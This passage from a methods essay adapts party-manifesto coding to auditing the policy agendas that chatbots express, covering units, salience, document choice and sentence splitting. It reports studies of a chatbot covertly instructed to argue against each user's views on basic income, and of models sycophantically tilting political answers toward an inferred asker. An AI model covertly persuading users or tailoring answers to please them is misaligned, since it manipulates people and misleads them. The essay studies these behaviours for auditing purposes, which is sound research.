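# What political science coding of party manifestos teaches about auditing AI-expressed agendas

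## What manifesto coders measure and what an AI audit would borrow

Before a national election, most parties publish a manifesto, which sets out what the party would do in government. Political scientists use content analysis to compare manifestos across countries and decades. They split each text into small pieces, give every piece a code from a fixed list of policy categories, and count the codes. The counts show how much of a manifesto is about welfare or defence, and with some further assumptions researchers can use them to place a party on a left-right scale. Researchers have done this on a large scale since 1979, and in that time they have run into most of the problems the method can cause and published figures on many of them.

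People who audit language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a related problem. Models produce a great deal of text about public policy, and an auditor may want to know which problems that text raises, which remedies it favours and which it leaves out. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics. In its experiments, AI systems changed people's policy views more than elite competitive debaters did. Ordinary use seems to persuade people much less. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot that argued covertly with its users about one policy for eight weeks moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for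 a single openly persuasive conversation.

### Two projects and two purposes

The Manifesto Project goes back to a coding scheme that David Robertson published in 1976. In 1979 Ian Budge started the Manifesto Research Group, whose members coded election programmes to estimate parties' policy preferences (Volkens, *Manifesto Coding Instructions*, 2002). For the first decade each member was responsible for their own data, and the group relied on long discussions to keep the coding sound. In 1989 the work became the Comparative Manifestos Project, and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center began providing resources. The German Research Foundation (DFG) began funding the present project, formally Manifesto Research on Political Representation (MARPOR), in 2009. DFG's page *Manifesto Research on Political Representation (MARPOR)* gives the dates of all three phases.

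*Manifesto Project Dataset* (Lehmann, Franzmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection that covers more than 1,000 parties in over 50 countries, starting in 1945. An older release, *Manifesto Project Main Dataset (Party Preferences)* (Volkens, Krause and colleagues, 2019), listed 4,456 manifestos by 1,133 parties at 738 elections, and the project has kept adding more since. *Politik er-zählbar machen* (Al-Gaddooa, Döring and colleagues, 2025) reviews almost fifty years of this coding.

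Some of that coding work is hard for others to reuse. Merz, of the Berlin centre, described an earlier stage of the project's online text collection, when only 600 of its more than 1,800 machine-readable documents had codes attached to the individual units. For the rest, later researchers could look up the totals in the main dataset but could not see in the digital text which code each sentence had received. An auditor can avoid that loss with very little effort by storing every unit with its code from the start.

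The Comparative Agendas Project (CAP) grew out of the US Policy Agendas Project, which Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner began in 1993 to record which issues got the federal government's attention. An early proposal to trace the congressional agenda over more than forty years was rejected as impossible. The US records now cover more than a million government activities going back to 1947, and sister projects elsewhere sort their own laws, hearings and news stories into a common list of topics. By March 2016, one website offered comparable data from 20 countries, two US states and the European Union, according to UT Austin's *Website Permits Global Policy Analysis Across Time and Place* (2016). *Comparative Policy Agendas* (Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman, 2019) gives the number of countries as over twenty.

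Budge and his colleagues wanted to compare what parties prefer, which is why many of their categories have a direction (in favour of a larger welfare state, for example). Their left-right index, RILE, depends on those directions. Jones and Baumgartner wanted to know when a government turns to an issue and how much attention it gives that issue. A CAP coder therefore records what a hearing is about, but not who was for or against. Attention seemed worth measuring by itself because Baumgartner and Jones had found, in work published in 1993, that dramatic policy changes generally came with heightened government attention to the issue.

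### The basic terms

These two sentences come from an invented manifesto: "We will build 20,000 council homes a year. Landlords will need a good reason to evict a tenant."

A **unit** is a piece of text that receives one code. Splitting this passage at full stops gives two units, though the Manifesto Project's own unit, the quasi-sentence, can be shorter than a sentence. A **category** is a heading on the coder's list. A CAP coder would probably file both units under housing, while a Manifesto Project coder would code each by the kind of policy it favours, perhaps more public provision for the first and tighter market rules for the second.

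**Salience** is the share of the text that a topic gets. If only two of the manifesto's 200 units concern housing, the salience of housing is 1 percent. **Position** is the side a text takes. If a rival party also gave housing two of 200 units, but promised to sell off council homes and make evictions easier, it would match the first party on salience and oppose it on position.

**Reliability** is the degree to which repeated or independent coding gives the same result. If one coder puts the eviction sentence under housing and another puts it under legal rights, the salience of housing halves or doubles depending on the coder. **Validity** is the degree to which the coding measures what researchers think it measures. Even if both coders agreed on every unit, the figure of 1 percent could still badly understate the party's interest in housing, perhaps because the party had published a separate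 housing plan a month earlier.

### Competing by emphasis

The Manifesto Project based its counting on salience theory, a theory of how parties compete. Robertson, and later Budge, argued that parties mostly emphasize different topics instead of debating the same ones. No party campaigns for worse hospitals or more burglary. A party trusted on health talks about health, a rival trusted on taxes talks about taxes, and each hopes voters will have its topic in mind when they vote. If the theory is right, a researcher can learn most of what separates two parties from the share of text each gives to each topic, without recording whether either is for or against a policy.

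The claim that parties compete by stressing different issues, rather than by taking opposite sides, is too strong as a general law. Parties do take opposite sides on abortion and on membership of the European Union, and a long passage on immigration can favour it or oppose it. The Manifesto Project allows for some of this by splitting certain issues into two categories, one for and one against. Parties also stress issues for reasons other than strategy, as when they all write about flood defences after a flood.

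Only part of the theory carries over to an audit. Its central observation, that two bodies of text can differ a great deal without contradicting each other, is as true of chatbot answers as of manifestos. The part that doesn't carry over is the explanation that parties choose their emphasis to win votes from rivals. Because of that explanation, a researcher who finds that crime takes up 15 percent of a manifesto has some reason to infer that the party wants voters to judge it on crime. An auditor who finds the same share in a model's answers needs some other argument to infer anything beyond the share itself.

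Counting still has a practical use, because the number of claims people read appears to affect how far their opinions move. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about ten British policy issues. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and, in a later study, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The volume of claims best accounted for this lead. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of checkable factual claims in a conversation explained 89 percent of the variation in how far opinion moved, compared with 75 percent for the number of accurate claims. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, its claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and its 4.1-point lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

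This supports counting only indirectly. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims in openly persuasive conversations, which is quite different from measuring the share of topics in everyday answers, and the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Still, it would be odd to look only at a model's verdict on an issue when the amount of material on one side seems to account for so much of the persuasion.

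### What a questionnaire cannot pick up

A common way to measure a model's politics is to give it a questionnaire like the ones voters take online, which scores its answers to a list of propositions on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Questionnaires are cheap and easy to repeat, and they allow comparison with human respondents. They may be all an auditor needs to measure a model's position on a named issue. But whoever writes the propositions chooses the topics, and every model has to respond to all of them, so a questionnaire can't measure salience, or how much attention a model gives each topic when the choice is left open.

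Suppose the model picks "neutral" on the proposition that the government should cap rents, and a tenant then asks it what the city could do about high rents. The model proposes faster building permits, denser zoning, tax relief for developers and vouchers for poor households. It spends half the answer on zoning and doesn't mention rent caps. This answer is consistent with "neutral", but the questionnaire score doesn't capture which remedies the model chose, which one it stressed, or that it left out one many tenants would want to hear about. A coder with a fixed list of remedies would record the omission as a zero, but only if rent caps were on the list.

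An example cannot show how often the two methods would rank real models differently, which has to be measured. Some AI companies have already begun to use open-ended prompts in their own audits.

Open-ended coding describes a model's **expressed agenda**, which is the distribution of policy topics and stances over a defined body of its outputs. The term implies nothing about intentions. A lopsided expressed agenda might come from the training data, an instruction by the developer, the wording of the prompts or the auditor's choice of which outputs to include, and the distribution would look the same in each case.

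The chatbot that Velez and colleagues built shows why the definition needs both topics and stances. It was instructed to discuss universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, and to argue against whatever each user already believed. Opponents of UBI therefore read arguments for it, and supporters read arguments against it. Averaging the chatbot's stance over all users would have made the two sides partly cancel out, but comparing its topic counts with those of the unmodified chatbot in the control group would have shown that UBI came up more often than it should. Unit-by-unit coding could also have shown that passages in favour often argued the case outright without mentioning drawbacks, whereas passages against often began by granting the policy's supposed benefits.

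### How a model differs from a party

A party's leaders or members approve its manifesto, journalists quote it back at ministers, and Lehmann and colleagues treat manifestos as the only authoritative policy statements that parties make. Researchers can therefore infer a party's preferences from the text. Nobody ratifies a chatbot's answer about welfare, and nobody will be in office to carry it out. Some developers publish documents on how their models ought to behave, but these describe the outputs the developer hopes for, and an auditor needs to know what the models actually produce. CAP is a better precedent because its coders sort thousands of hearings and news stories that have no common author, and their counts are meant to show only which topics received attention.

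The dependence on requests is harder to get around. The committee that drafts a manifesto chooses its subjects, but a model writes in response to requests, and the person asking has usually picked the topic. If an auditor asks a model a hundred questions about housing, the measured salience of housing will be near 100 percent because of the questions chosen.

Velez and colleagues faced a similar obstacle when they tried to expose users to arguments about UBI. They chose the topic partly because conversations about jobs, money and AI offer many openings for it, but after five weeks only a third of treated users had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and economic conversation starters to its home page. Even so, 40 percent of treated users never saw UBI mentioned. Over the eight weeks, users assigned arguments in favour averaged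 3.0 conversations that touched on UBI, and those assigned arguments against averaged 1.8, although the researchers were paying for at least ten conversations a week.

Such small doses probably explain much of the weak result. The 1-point shift has a 95 percent interval from −1.6 to 3.7, and the effect on a finer three-question index was 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely detectable. But the experiment tested only one policy and one covert instruction. It did not test a slant spread thinly over many topics that would come up in most conversations.

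When the same request is repeated, the wording of a model's answer changes, and sometimes the list of remedies does too. A user's earlier conversations can also alter the answer, and developers replace their models far more often than parties rewrite their programmes. A manifesto coder can read the whole text, whereas an auditor only ever has a sample of an unlimited number of answers. But while a model is still available, an auditor can change one line of the request and run it again, a thousand times if the budget allows, to find out how much of the emphasis came from the request. Manifesto coders cannot run this test, because no one can have a party of 1983 write its manifesto again from an altered brief.

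## Deciding which model outputs to code

In an election year a party may publish a full programme, a leader's speech, a magazine and many local leaflets. A coder who picks the wrong one will get misleading numbers, however careful the coding. The Manifesto Project has rules for this choice, but its researchers have not always managed to follow them, and critics have traced some very odd party positions to the documents that were coded.

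### Why the project codes election programmes

Volkens gives four reasons for using election programmes. They cover a wide range of policy themes. They carry authority, because a party convention usually ratifies them. They represent the whole party rather than one faction or politician. Parties issue them before every election, so researchers can follow changes over time.

Coders skip statistics, tables of contents and section headings, as well as any introductory remarks by the party leader, which do not count as an authoritative statement by the party. Everything else goes into the total from which the project calculates its percentages.

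Some parties do not distribute a programme. The handbook then tells the coder to find the document closest to an "ideal type", one that summarises the party's authoritative policy positions for the campaign. The coder may have to use a newspaper's summary of the party's pledges or a spokesman's account of its goals. In practice the project has also accepted speeches by party leaders, which seems inconsistent with its rule that a leader's introduction to a programme doesn't count.

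### What substitute documents did to the scores

Hansen (2008), in *Back to the archives?*, checked the original Danish documents and found that several were not national manifestos. The Liberals' text for 1964 was a speech by a politician who did not lead the party, and it was circulated in a single constituency. The text for the left-wing Unity List in the 1994 national election came from a Copenhagen city election the year before. For the Justice Party in 1953, the project had coded a selection of policies compiled by a Social Democratic think tank, including some of the think tank's own comments. The documents also varied in length, with the Social Democrats' ranging from 594 to 15,273 words.

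Coders could not fit 30.2 percent of the Danish units into any category, compared with 6.1 percent in the rest of the dataset. The resulting left-right positions were hard to believe. The Progress Party came out in the centre in 1973, although most students of Danish politics would put it on the far right.

Hansen did not find and recode the proper manifestos, so he cannot separate the effect of bad documents from the effect of bad coding. Both probably contributed. He names no doubtful document for the Conservatives, yet coders left 21.4 percent of the party's units without a category.

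Even a draft of the right manifesto can be a poor substitute for the final version, and Hansen found two drafts among the Danish texts. *The Manifesto Corpus* (Merz, Regel and Lewandowski 2016) compared the drafts of two German manifestos from 2013 with the final versions. Party members had added almost half of the Greens' statements at the convention, but only 15 percent of the Social Democrats'. Someone who coded the drafts would have missed far more of the Greens' programme than of the Social Democrats'. *Challenges for estimating policy preferences* (Benoit, Bräuninger and Debus 2009) also found that incorrect versions of German manifestos can bias estimates of party positions.

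The Greek case is harder to settle. Dinas and Gemenis (2010), in *Measuring Parties' Ideological Positions with Manifesto Data*, showed that the project's standard left-right index placed the Greek communists, among the most radical in Western Europe, to the right of the socialists. In 1985 and 1996 the communists shared a position with the conservatives. Members of the project had explained this by the coalition that the two parties formed in 1989, but the gap between them was wider that year than at any other election from 1974 to 1996. Dinas and Gemenis blamed the index. When they combined the same category counts differently, the correlation with expert judgements of the parties rose from 0.67 to 0.89.

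Two years later Gemenis, writing alone, blamed the documents. *How to scale coded text units without bias* (Benoit, Laver and colleagues 2012) summarises the argument. The project had coded Greek leaders' speeches as if they were manifestos. The speeches contained a lot about political authority and social harmony, which RILE counts as right-wing. Substitute documents also tend to contain more material that fits no category, which pulls a party's score towards the centre. For example, if a left-wing party's text has 100 units, of which 50 are left-wing and none right-wing, its score is −50, because RILE subtracts the left percentage from the right one. Adding 50 units that praise the leader and attack the other parties, and fit no category, changes the score to −33, although the party's policies are the same.

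Benoit and colleagues accept this diagnosis but think a better index would fix much of the problem. They also cite an earlier finding that both left-wing and right-wing cabinets refer to government authority more often in their official declarations than parties do in their manifestos. A text's genre alone can therefore change its measured position, which should concern anyone comparing a chatbot's essays with its bullet-point advice.

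The project's team has conceded part of the criticism. Merz and colleagues write that substitutes occur only in a "few cases", whereas Gemenis considered the number significant. Merz and colleagues accept that their collection inherits the problem and that they cannot fully resolve it. They label each document by type, so a researcher who distrusts speeches can leave them out. Auditors should similarly store the full request and settings with every answer.

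### What takes the place of the manifesto

A model has no document of this kind. An auditor can reproduce two of the handbook's four advantages by choosing a broad list of topics and putting the same requests to each new version of the model. The auditor can't reproduce the other two, because no single answer is authoritative or represents all the others. The auditor has to define a **population**, the full set of outputs the audit's conclusions are about, and sample from it.

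An auditor first has to choose which kinds of request to test. A model that gives balanced answers to direct questions may still write one-sided blog posts, so an auditor who tests only one kind of request learns little about the other. The choice of topics matters just as much. Auditors who write the topic list alone will tend to include whatever has been in the news. They could instead draw it from CAP's topic list or from records of what people ask chatbots.

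The wording of a request can suggest an answer. "What should the government do about high rents?" presupposes that the government should do something, and "How can we get more homes built?" presupposes a particular remedy. It seems safer to write several versions of each request and average over the results than to search for one perfect wording. A model may also stress different remedies in Spanish and in English. An English-only audit can still be useful if its author doesn't present the result as a description of the model in general.

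Auditors can easily overlook system prompts, the instructions that a developer or business places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Consumer chatbots generally have them, but researchers often reach the same model through a programming interface without one, which may produce different text from what most people see. Personas may also change the output, whether the auditor gives the model a role to play or describes the user as, say, a retired teacher. Because a model's answers to the same request vary, an auditor can collect several, which also helps later in estimating uncertainty.

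There are too many combinations to cover them all. Fifty topics in four wordings, five languages, three system prompts and four personas, sampled ten times each, would produce 120,000 answers per model. It is more sensible to fix most of these choices, report them with the results, and vary the rest on a small subset to see how much they matter.

### From multiple-choice tests to writing tasks

Early audits mostly used forced-choice questionnaires, most often the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 propositions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, a 2024 critique by Paul Röttger and colleagues, found that most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the listed options. The models tested in the paper gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also depended on how they were forced and how the proposition was phrased, and changed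 again when they could reply at length.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) coded the quiz's items by hand in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* and found another flaw. Agreement counts as right-wing on 36 propositions and as left-wing on only 20, so a respondent who tended to agree would score about 0.26 points too far to the right. This flaw can't explain language models' results, since they score on the left, but it shows how the mix of items can shift a score.

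Direct opinion questions ("What do you think about rent control?") have no fixed options, so the model can give reasons, qualify them or decline to take a side. But developers may train models to be cautious when asked for their opinion, and a cautious reply reveals little about what the same model would write for a user who wanted a speech or an essay.

Röttger and another group of colleagues took up that problem in 2025 with *IssueBench*, a set of 2.49 million prompts for measuring bias in writing assistance. They collected about 3,900 templates, such as a request to write a blog post about some issue, and 212 political issues, both from real conversations between users and chatbots. They then combined every template with a neutral, a favourable and a hostile version of every issue. The neutral version shows which way a model leans when the user has given no direction. The other two show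 whether it will write for either side. Slanted answers were common, and the slants were very similar across models. On a subset of issues where the researchers could compare the models with American voters, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

Writing tasks of this kind look clearly better than a questionnaire for auditing text that people will read. The variety of templates also makes it unlikely that a result depends on one odd phrase. But *IssueBench* cannot measure an expressed agenda as it stands. Like a questionnaire, it fixes the issue in advance, and an overall judgement that a text favours AI regulation does not record which regulations the text proposed. An auditor interested in remedies can use *IssueBench*'s realistic requests but name only a problem, leaving the model to choose the solutions.

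### Who seems to be asking

Even a plain question may hint at who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether such hints change the results of political audits. They had reason to suspect they would, because language models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to adapt answers to what the user seems to believe or want.

In April 2026 the researchers gave 1,643 items to six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1). The items were the 62 from the Political Compass Test, 25 from a Pew Research Center political quiz, and 1,556 from Pew's surveys of Americans. In this first phase the prompts contained only the question and the answer options. All six models' answers leaned left on all three sets of items.

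For the survey items, Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far each model's answer lay from those of Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning respondents. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match the other, and divided it by the largest possible distance. In an invented item with four options, half the Democrats choose option 1 and half option 2, while the Republicans split evenly between 3 and 4. A model that picks option 2 is on average half a step from the Democrats and one and a half steps from the Republicans. Dividing by the maximum of three steps gives distances of 0.17 and 0.50, so the model counts as closer to the Democrats.

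The second phase used the two quizzes and the 500 survey items that divided the parties most, for a total of 587 items. Each model answered every item under six conditions that differed only in a sentence about the asker. The two phases together produced 30,990 responses.

| Asker described in the prompt | Share of the 500 survey items on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody (the default) | 70–77% |
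| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the default |
| Researcher at a progressive think tank | Small change |
| Researcher at a conservative think tank | Large fall |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

One sentence from a supposed conservative Republican cut the share by between 28 and 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and left all six models closer to Republicans on most items. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six moved from the left half to the right. The progressive sentence raised the share by only 10 to 17 points. Measured by distance, the average shift was 0.081 to the right and 0.010 to the left, a ratio of about eight. The asymmetry is solid, but the ratio deserves little weight because its denominator is close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four draws per item, the shift towards Democrats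 under the progressive sentence vanished, while the shift away from them under the conservative one held at 0.150.

Their explanation is that the models already assume the default asker wants a left-leaning answer, so describing the asker as progressive changes little. To check this, they asked each model which option the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most divisive items. The models named the Democrats' preferred option 75 percent of the time when no asker was described, 87 percent when the asker was progressive, and 19 percent when the asker was conservative. When asked an open question about who was likely to be asking, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of replies, and usually cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

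Some of the evidence fits less well. The models also rated the default asker's politics on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), and the average was 3.9, almost exactly in the middle. Törnberg and Schimmel also report that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80), which they interpret as accommodation. But there are only six models, and one would expect some correlation anyway because the movement is measured from the default score.

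A simpler objection is that a model might read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes. But in the think-tank conditions, the researcher merely mentions an employer and doesn't tell the model to adopt any view. The same lopsided pattern still appeared in a weaker form, which suggests that role-playing isn't the only cause.

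The most useful result for an auditor seeking neutral wording comes from a smaller test with three askers of no stated party. On the same 30 items, a student doing civics homework moved the average distance from Democrats by −0.008, a retiree by +0.032 and an "ordinary American" by +0.035, while the conservative Republican moved it by +0.469. So the default prompt is roughly representative of ordinary, non-partisan users, who would see the left lean it reveals, but not of self-declared conservatives. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that auditors vary the asker systematically and report how far the answers move, alongside the default score. This seems more honest than calling any single prompt neutral.

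All of this evidence comes from six models' multiple-choice answers to questions about American politics. It is unclear whether the list of remedies in a longer answer shifts as much. It might shift less, because a request for practical advice looks less like a survey, or more, because a 300-word answer can be tailored to please someone in many more ways than a single letter can.

### The running example

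The later sections use one audit for their arithmetic. **It is invented, and so are all its numbers.** An auditor wants to compare the remedies that two models, A and B, propose for common policy problems. The auditor picks 50 problems, such as high rents, hospital waiting times and youth unemployment, and writes each as a request in four wordings. For rents, these are:

- What should the government do about high rents?
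- Rents are too high. What would help?
- What are the main options for dealing with high rents?
- Why are rents so high, and what could change that?

Each model therefore gives 200 answers averaging about 12 units each, or roughly 2,400 units per model. Every request is in English and starts a new conversation, with no system prompt and no description of the asker. The auditor samples one answer per request. This population is narrow, and the auditor should describe it as what A and B propose when someone asks, in plain English, about one of these 50 problems.

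All four wordings are requests for explanation or advice, which keeps the genre fixed and avoids a mixture like the one created by including Greek speeches among the manifestos. The first wording mentions the government and the third encourages a long list, and either could affect which remedies appear. Because both models receive all four wordings, the comparison between them does not depend on one phrasing. To check whether the asker's apparent politics affect the answers, the auditor could repeat ten of the problems with a conservative introduction and again with a progressive one, which would add 80 answers per model.

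Before reading any answers, the auditor should also write a rule for what to leave out. The rule can exclude offers of further help at the end of a reply, much as manifesto coders exclude tables of contents. Headings need more thought because a chatbot often puts the remedy in a bold heading and only the details underneath. The auditor should keep refusals in the records and count them separately. Törnberg and Schimmel excluded responses they could not parse, 6.8 percent in the first phase and 5.5 percent in the second. Such exclusions matter more if the failures cluster on the most contested topics than if they occur at random.

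Filler can distort the comparison just as it did for the Greek parties. Suppose 240 of A's 2,400 units propose tighter rules for markets, a salience of 10 percent. B also has 2,400 units, but a quarter of them are disclaimers and advice to consult an expert. Of the remaining 1,800 policy units, 180 propose tighter market rules. Dividing by all 2,400 units gives B a salience of 7.5 percent, so B appears to emphasize regulation less than A only because its answers contain more filler. Dividing by the policy units alone gives 10 percent for both.

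## Dividing text into units

A salience figure is one count of units divided by another, so it depends on where the coder divides the text. Content analysts call this division unitising. The Manifesto Project relies on the coder's judgement, while some of its critics would prefer to use punctuation. The bullets and bold headings in chatbot answers make both methods harder to apply.

### The quasi-sentence

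The Manifesto Project's unit is the **quasi-sentence**, which Volkens defines as a set of words containing exactly one political idea. It ends where the idea ends or at a full stop, whichever comes first, so it can be shorter than a sentence but not longer.

"We will cut taxes and reduce our military forces" has two units because it contains two ideas, "We will cut taxes" and "We will reduce our military forces". A coder who is unsure how many units a sentence has can try rewriting it as several short sentences, repeating nouns and verbs where necessary. "Because we want freedom, we need strong military forces" becomes "We want freedom" and "We need strong military forces", so it also has two units.

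Several measures within one policy field are a harder case, since one could call them a single idea. Volkens counts each distinct measure, however briefly the party mentions it. In the handbook's foreign-policy example, a party announces new initiatives and then lists six of them, which gives seven units:

| Unit | Code |
|---|---|
| New initiatives in international policy | Internationalism: positive |
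| Promote peace | Peace |
| Ban chemical weapons | Military: negative |
| Refuse to deploy Cruise missiles | Military: negative |
| Begin talks on removing nuclear bases | Military: negative |
| Increase aid to developing countries | Internationalism: positive |
| Protect the status of refugees | Freedom and human rights |

Three of the seven units fall under "Military: negative", a share of 43 percent. If the party puts the same six promises into one long sentence, separated by commas, Volkens still counts seven units. A coder who goes by full stops finds only two, the announcement and the long sentence. The announcement counts as internationalism, and the long sentence can have only one code. If the coder picks "Military: negative", because half the promises belong there, the share is 50 percent. With any other code it is zero.

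Counting ideas seems the better method here, but it can also give odd results. One of the handbook's practice texts, from the 1983 manifesto of Britain's Liberal/SDP Alliance, includes a sentence that calls unemployment a scandal and lists its harms. Volkens cuts it into seven units with six codes. For instance, lost careers count under labour groups, and "fuelling hopelessness and crime" counts under law and order. One could just as well read the whole sentence as a single complaint about unemployment. Volkens also treats "The immediate priority is to reduce unemployment. Why?" as one unit, although by the handbook's rule the unit should have ended at the full stop.

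*Back to the basics* (Cova 2023) quotes the 2021 edition of the handbook, in which a unit is one statement or "message" and coders usually give goals precedence over means when choosing a code. Cova wanted to know how much parties write about specific policies, such as the minimum wage, and objects that a unit defined this way need not be about a policy. An auditor who studies remedies has the same difficulty. In "We will cap rents so that nurses can live near their hospitals", the goal is to help nurses, but the auditor is looking for the rent cap.

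### How far coders disagree about the cuts

*Day 3*, Benoit's (2011) lecture slides on content analysis, plots how many quasi-sentences different coders found in the same Manifesto Project test text. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, was 19. The chart's axis runs from 120 to 220, so that is somewhere between 9 and 16 percent of the total. Two coders who agreed on the meaning of every passage could still report different percentages, because they would be dividing by different totals.

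The real disagreement may well be larger. Däubler, Benoit and colleagues (2012), in *Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts*, use what appear to be the same data, the unitising results from the project's training of new coders. They call it the largest test of its kind, though not a decisive one. Coders who did especially badly received corrections and tried again, and the results include only their second attempt. Comparing totals also misses some disagreements, since two coders can both find 160 units but divide the text in different places.

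Two examples show why coders differ. Benoit asks students to divide a short passage from a New Zealand manifesto. In the official answer, which has seven units, "National supports a policy of full employment and the dignity of labour" is two units, but a sentence predicting that inflation will destroy the economy "and cause untold misery" is only one. Däubler and colleagues give an Australian example in which a party affirms the need for both "production sustainability" and "environmental sustainability". The coder left the sentence whole and put it under environmental protection, but could plausibly have split it at the "and" and put the first half under productivity.

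Benoit describes the choice as a trade-off. A computer that splits text by a fixed rule will give the same units every time, so it is perfectly reliable. Trained people who split it by meaning may come closer to what the author was trying to convey, which would improve validity. But a small improvement would hardly justify the disagreement that human judgment introduces.

### Counting sentences instead

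The main alternative is the **natural sentence**, which anyone can identify from the punctuation. *A natural sentences approach to the computer coding of party manifestos* (2003) proposed it as a way to code new manifestos faster and to recode old ones when the categories change.

Däubler and colleagues compared quasi-sentences with natural sentences in manifestos that project coders had already marked by hand. They recorded 8,481 quasi-sentences and the natural sentence each one belonged to. *Coding Instructions and Dataset Description from Manifesto Text Unitization Study* (Benoit, Däubler and colleagues, 2011) sets out their rules. A sentence ends at a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or semicolon, but not at a colon. Each bullet point counts as a sentence, and the words that introduce a list belong to its first bullet. Headlines do not count.

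These rules remove nearly all the judgement, but layout still affects the number of units. The foreign-policy list above has seven natural sentences if the party uses bullets and two if it uses commas.

Recording the hand-marked manifestos revealed that some had no unit boundaries and that in others the number of codes in the margin did not match the number of marked units. An auditor should therefore store each unit with its code and its start and end positions in the original answer.

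Dolezal, Ennser-Jedenastik and colleagues report in *Analyzing Manifestos in their Electoral Context* that project coders left 84 percent of natural sentences whole and that 92 percent of sentences contained only one category. Coders therefore split 16 percent of sentences, and in about half of those they gave every part the same code. Splitting such a sentence gives its topic more weight but reveals no new topic. Judgements about where to split sentences are hard to reproduce, and for most sentences they make little or no difference to the categories coders find, so Däubler and colleagues have a good case for using natural sentences as units.

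Manifesto coding has nevertheless stayed with quasi-sentences, as Nikolaev and Papay (2025) note in *Strategies for political-statement segmentation and labelling in unstructured text*. They trained a language model on hand-coded manifestos to split raw text and label the pieces, then tested it on countries it had not seen in training. They measured its accuracy with F1, which combines the share of the model's labelled units that were correct with the share of the correct units it found. The model scored 40.7 out of 100 when it had to find the boundaries itself and 48.6 when it was given the human coders' boundaries. But the correlation between its left-right scores and those based on human coding was almost the same, at 0.74 without the boundaries and 0.75 with them.

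The models in that study were small by current standards, so the low F1 scores are a poor guide to what newer models could do. The study is more informative about where boundary mistakes matter. They clearly hurt the coding of individual units, but many of them cancel out in a broad index that adds up hundreds of units. An auditor who wants to know whether a model recommends rent caps cannot count on mistakes cancelling out, because the answer may depend on a handful of units.

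### One statement per verb phrase

Dolezal and colleagues divided manifestos into smaller units than the Manifesto Project does. Their scheme, developed for the Austrian National Election Study, takes its rule from Noam Chomsky's grammar. The coder reduces each sentence to the shortest complete sentences it contains and makes one unit, called a "statement", for each verb phrase. A verb phrase here is a verb with its object, so one verb with six objects makes six statements.

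In 2006 the Austrian People's Party promised in a single sentence to secure a successful economy, reliable welfare, opportunities in learning and education, healthy food and a healthy environment. Coders divide this sentence into six statements. They give each statement one of more than 650 issue codes and a value of +1 if the party is for the issue, 0 if it is neutral or −1 if it is against it.

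A grammatical rule leaves less room for opinion than "one political idea" does, though applying it takes skilled coders. The Austrian team tested applicants on grammar, and in one round screened more than 130 people to hire seven. The rule also splits text where the meaning hardly changes. "Opportunities in learning" and "opportunities in education" are separate statements with the same issue code, so education makes up a third of the People's Party's sentence because the party used two related words.

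The scheme can record that a party raised an issue without assigning the party a position on it, which is especially useful for an audit. In 2008, for example, the Freedom Party wrote that more than 400,000 people in Austria care for relatives or close acquaintances at home, without indicating whether this was good or bad. Dolezal and colleagues call this a reality statement and count it towards the salience of home care but not towards the party's position on it. They treat attacks on rivals similarly. When the Greens blamed two other parties for the state of the environment, the coder recorded two statements that raised the salience of the environment but did not affect the Greens' position.

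Dolezal and colleagues found that only 36 percent of 12,852 sentences from three elections contained a single statement. With the full list of more than 650 issues, 33 percent of sentences contained at least two different issues. When the team grouped the issues into 15 broad areas, the figure fell to 17 percent. Coding whole sentences therefore loses more detail when the category list is longer. The team concludes that sentence coding would lose substantial policy detail, but that researchers could probably tolerate the loss if they only wanted left-right scores or the salience of very broad topics.

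Their own check suggests the loss is small even for the detailed list, at least in the aggregate. When they gave each sentence the most common issue among its statements and recalculated salience, the results correlated above 0.97 with the original figures in every election year, at all three levels of detail.

That number should be read with caution. A correlation across many issues can be very high even if the figure for one minor issue doubles, because that issue is still small next to the major ones. The sentence codes also came from the statement codes, just as Däubler and colleagues carried theirs over from quasi-sentences. In both cases, a coder who read only whole sentences might have chosen differently. Most importantly for an audit, a high correlation within a set of manifestos doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between a model that writes in bullets and one that writes in paragraphs.

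### Coding the whole item

CAP coders usually avoid the problem by giving a whole item, such as a law or a hearing, a single topic. The legislature has already separated one item from the next, so coders don't have to decide where each unit begins and ends. The drawback is that a hearing on rents that spends an hour on public transport counts only as housing.

This works well when most items have one topic. Nikolaev and Papay criticise an earlier attempt to apply the Manifesto Project's categories to whole parliamentary speeches because it relied on the strong assumption that each speech stayed on one narrow topic.

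In the hypothetical audit of models A and B, assigning one topic to each answer would be nearly useless, because the topics would merely reproduce the auditor's own list of 50 problems. The whole answer is still the right unit for some yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model refused or mentioned rent caps.

### How formatting alone can change salience

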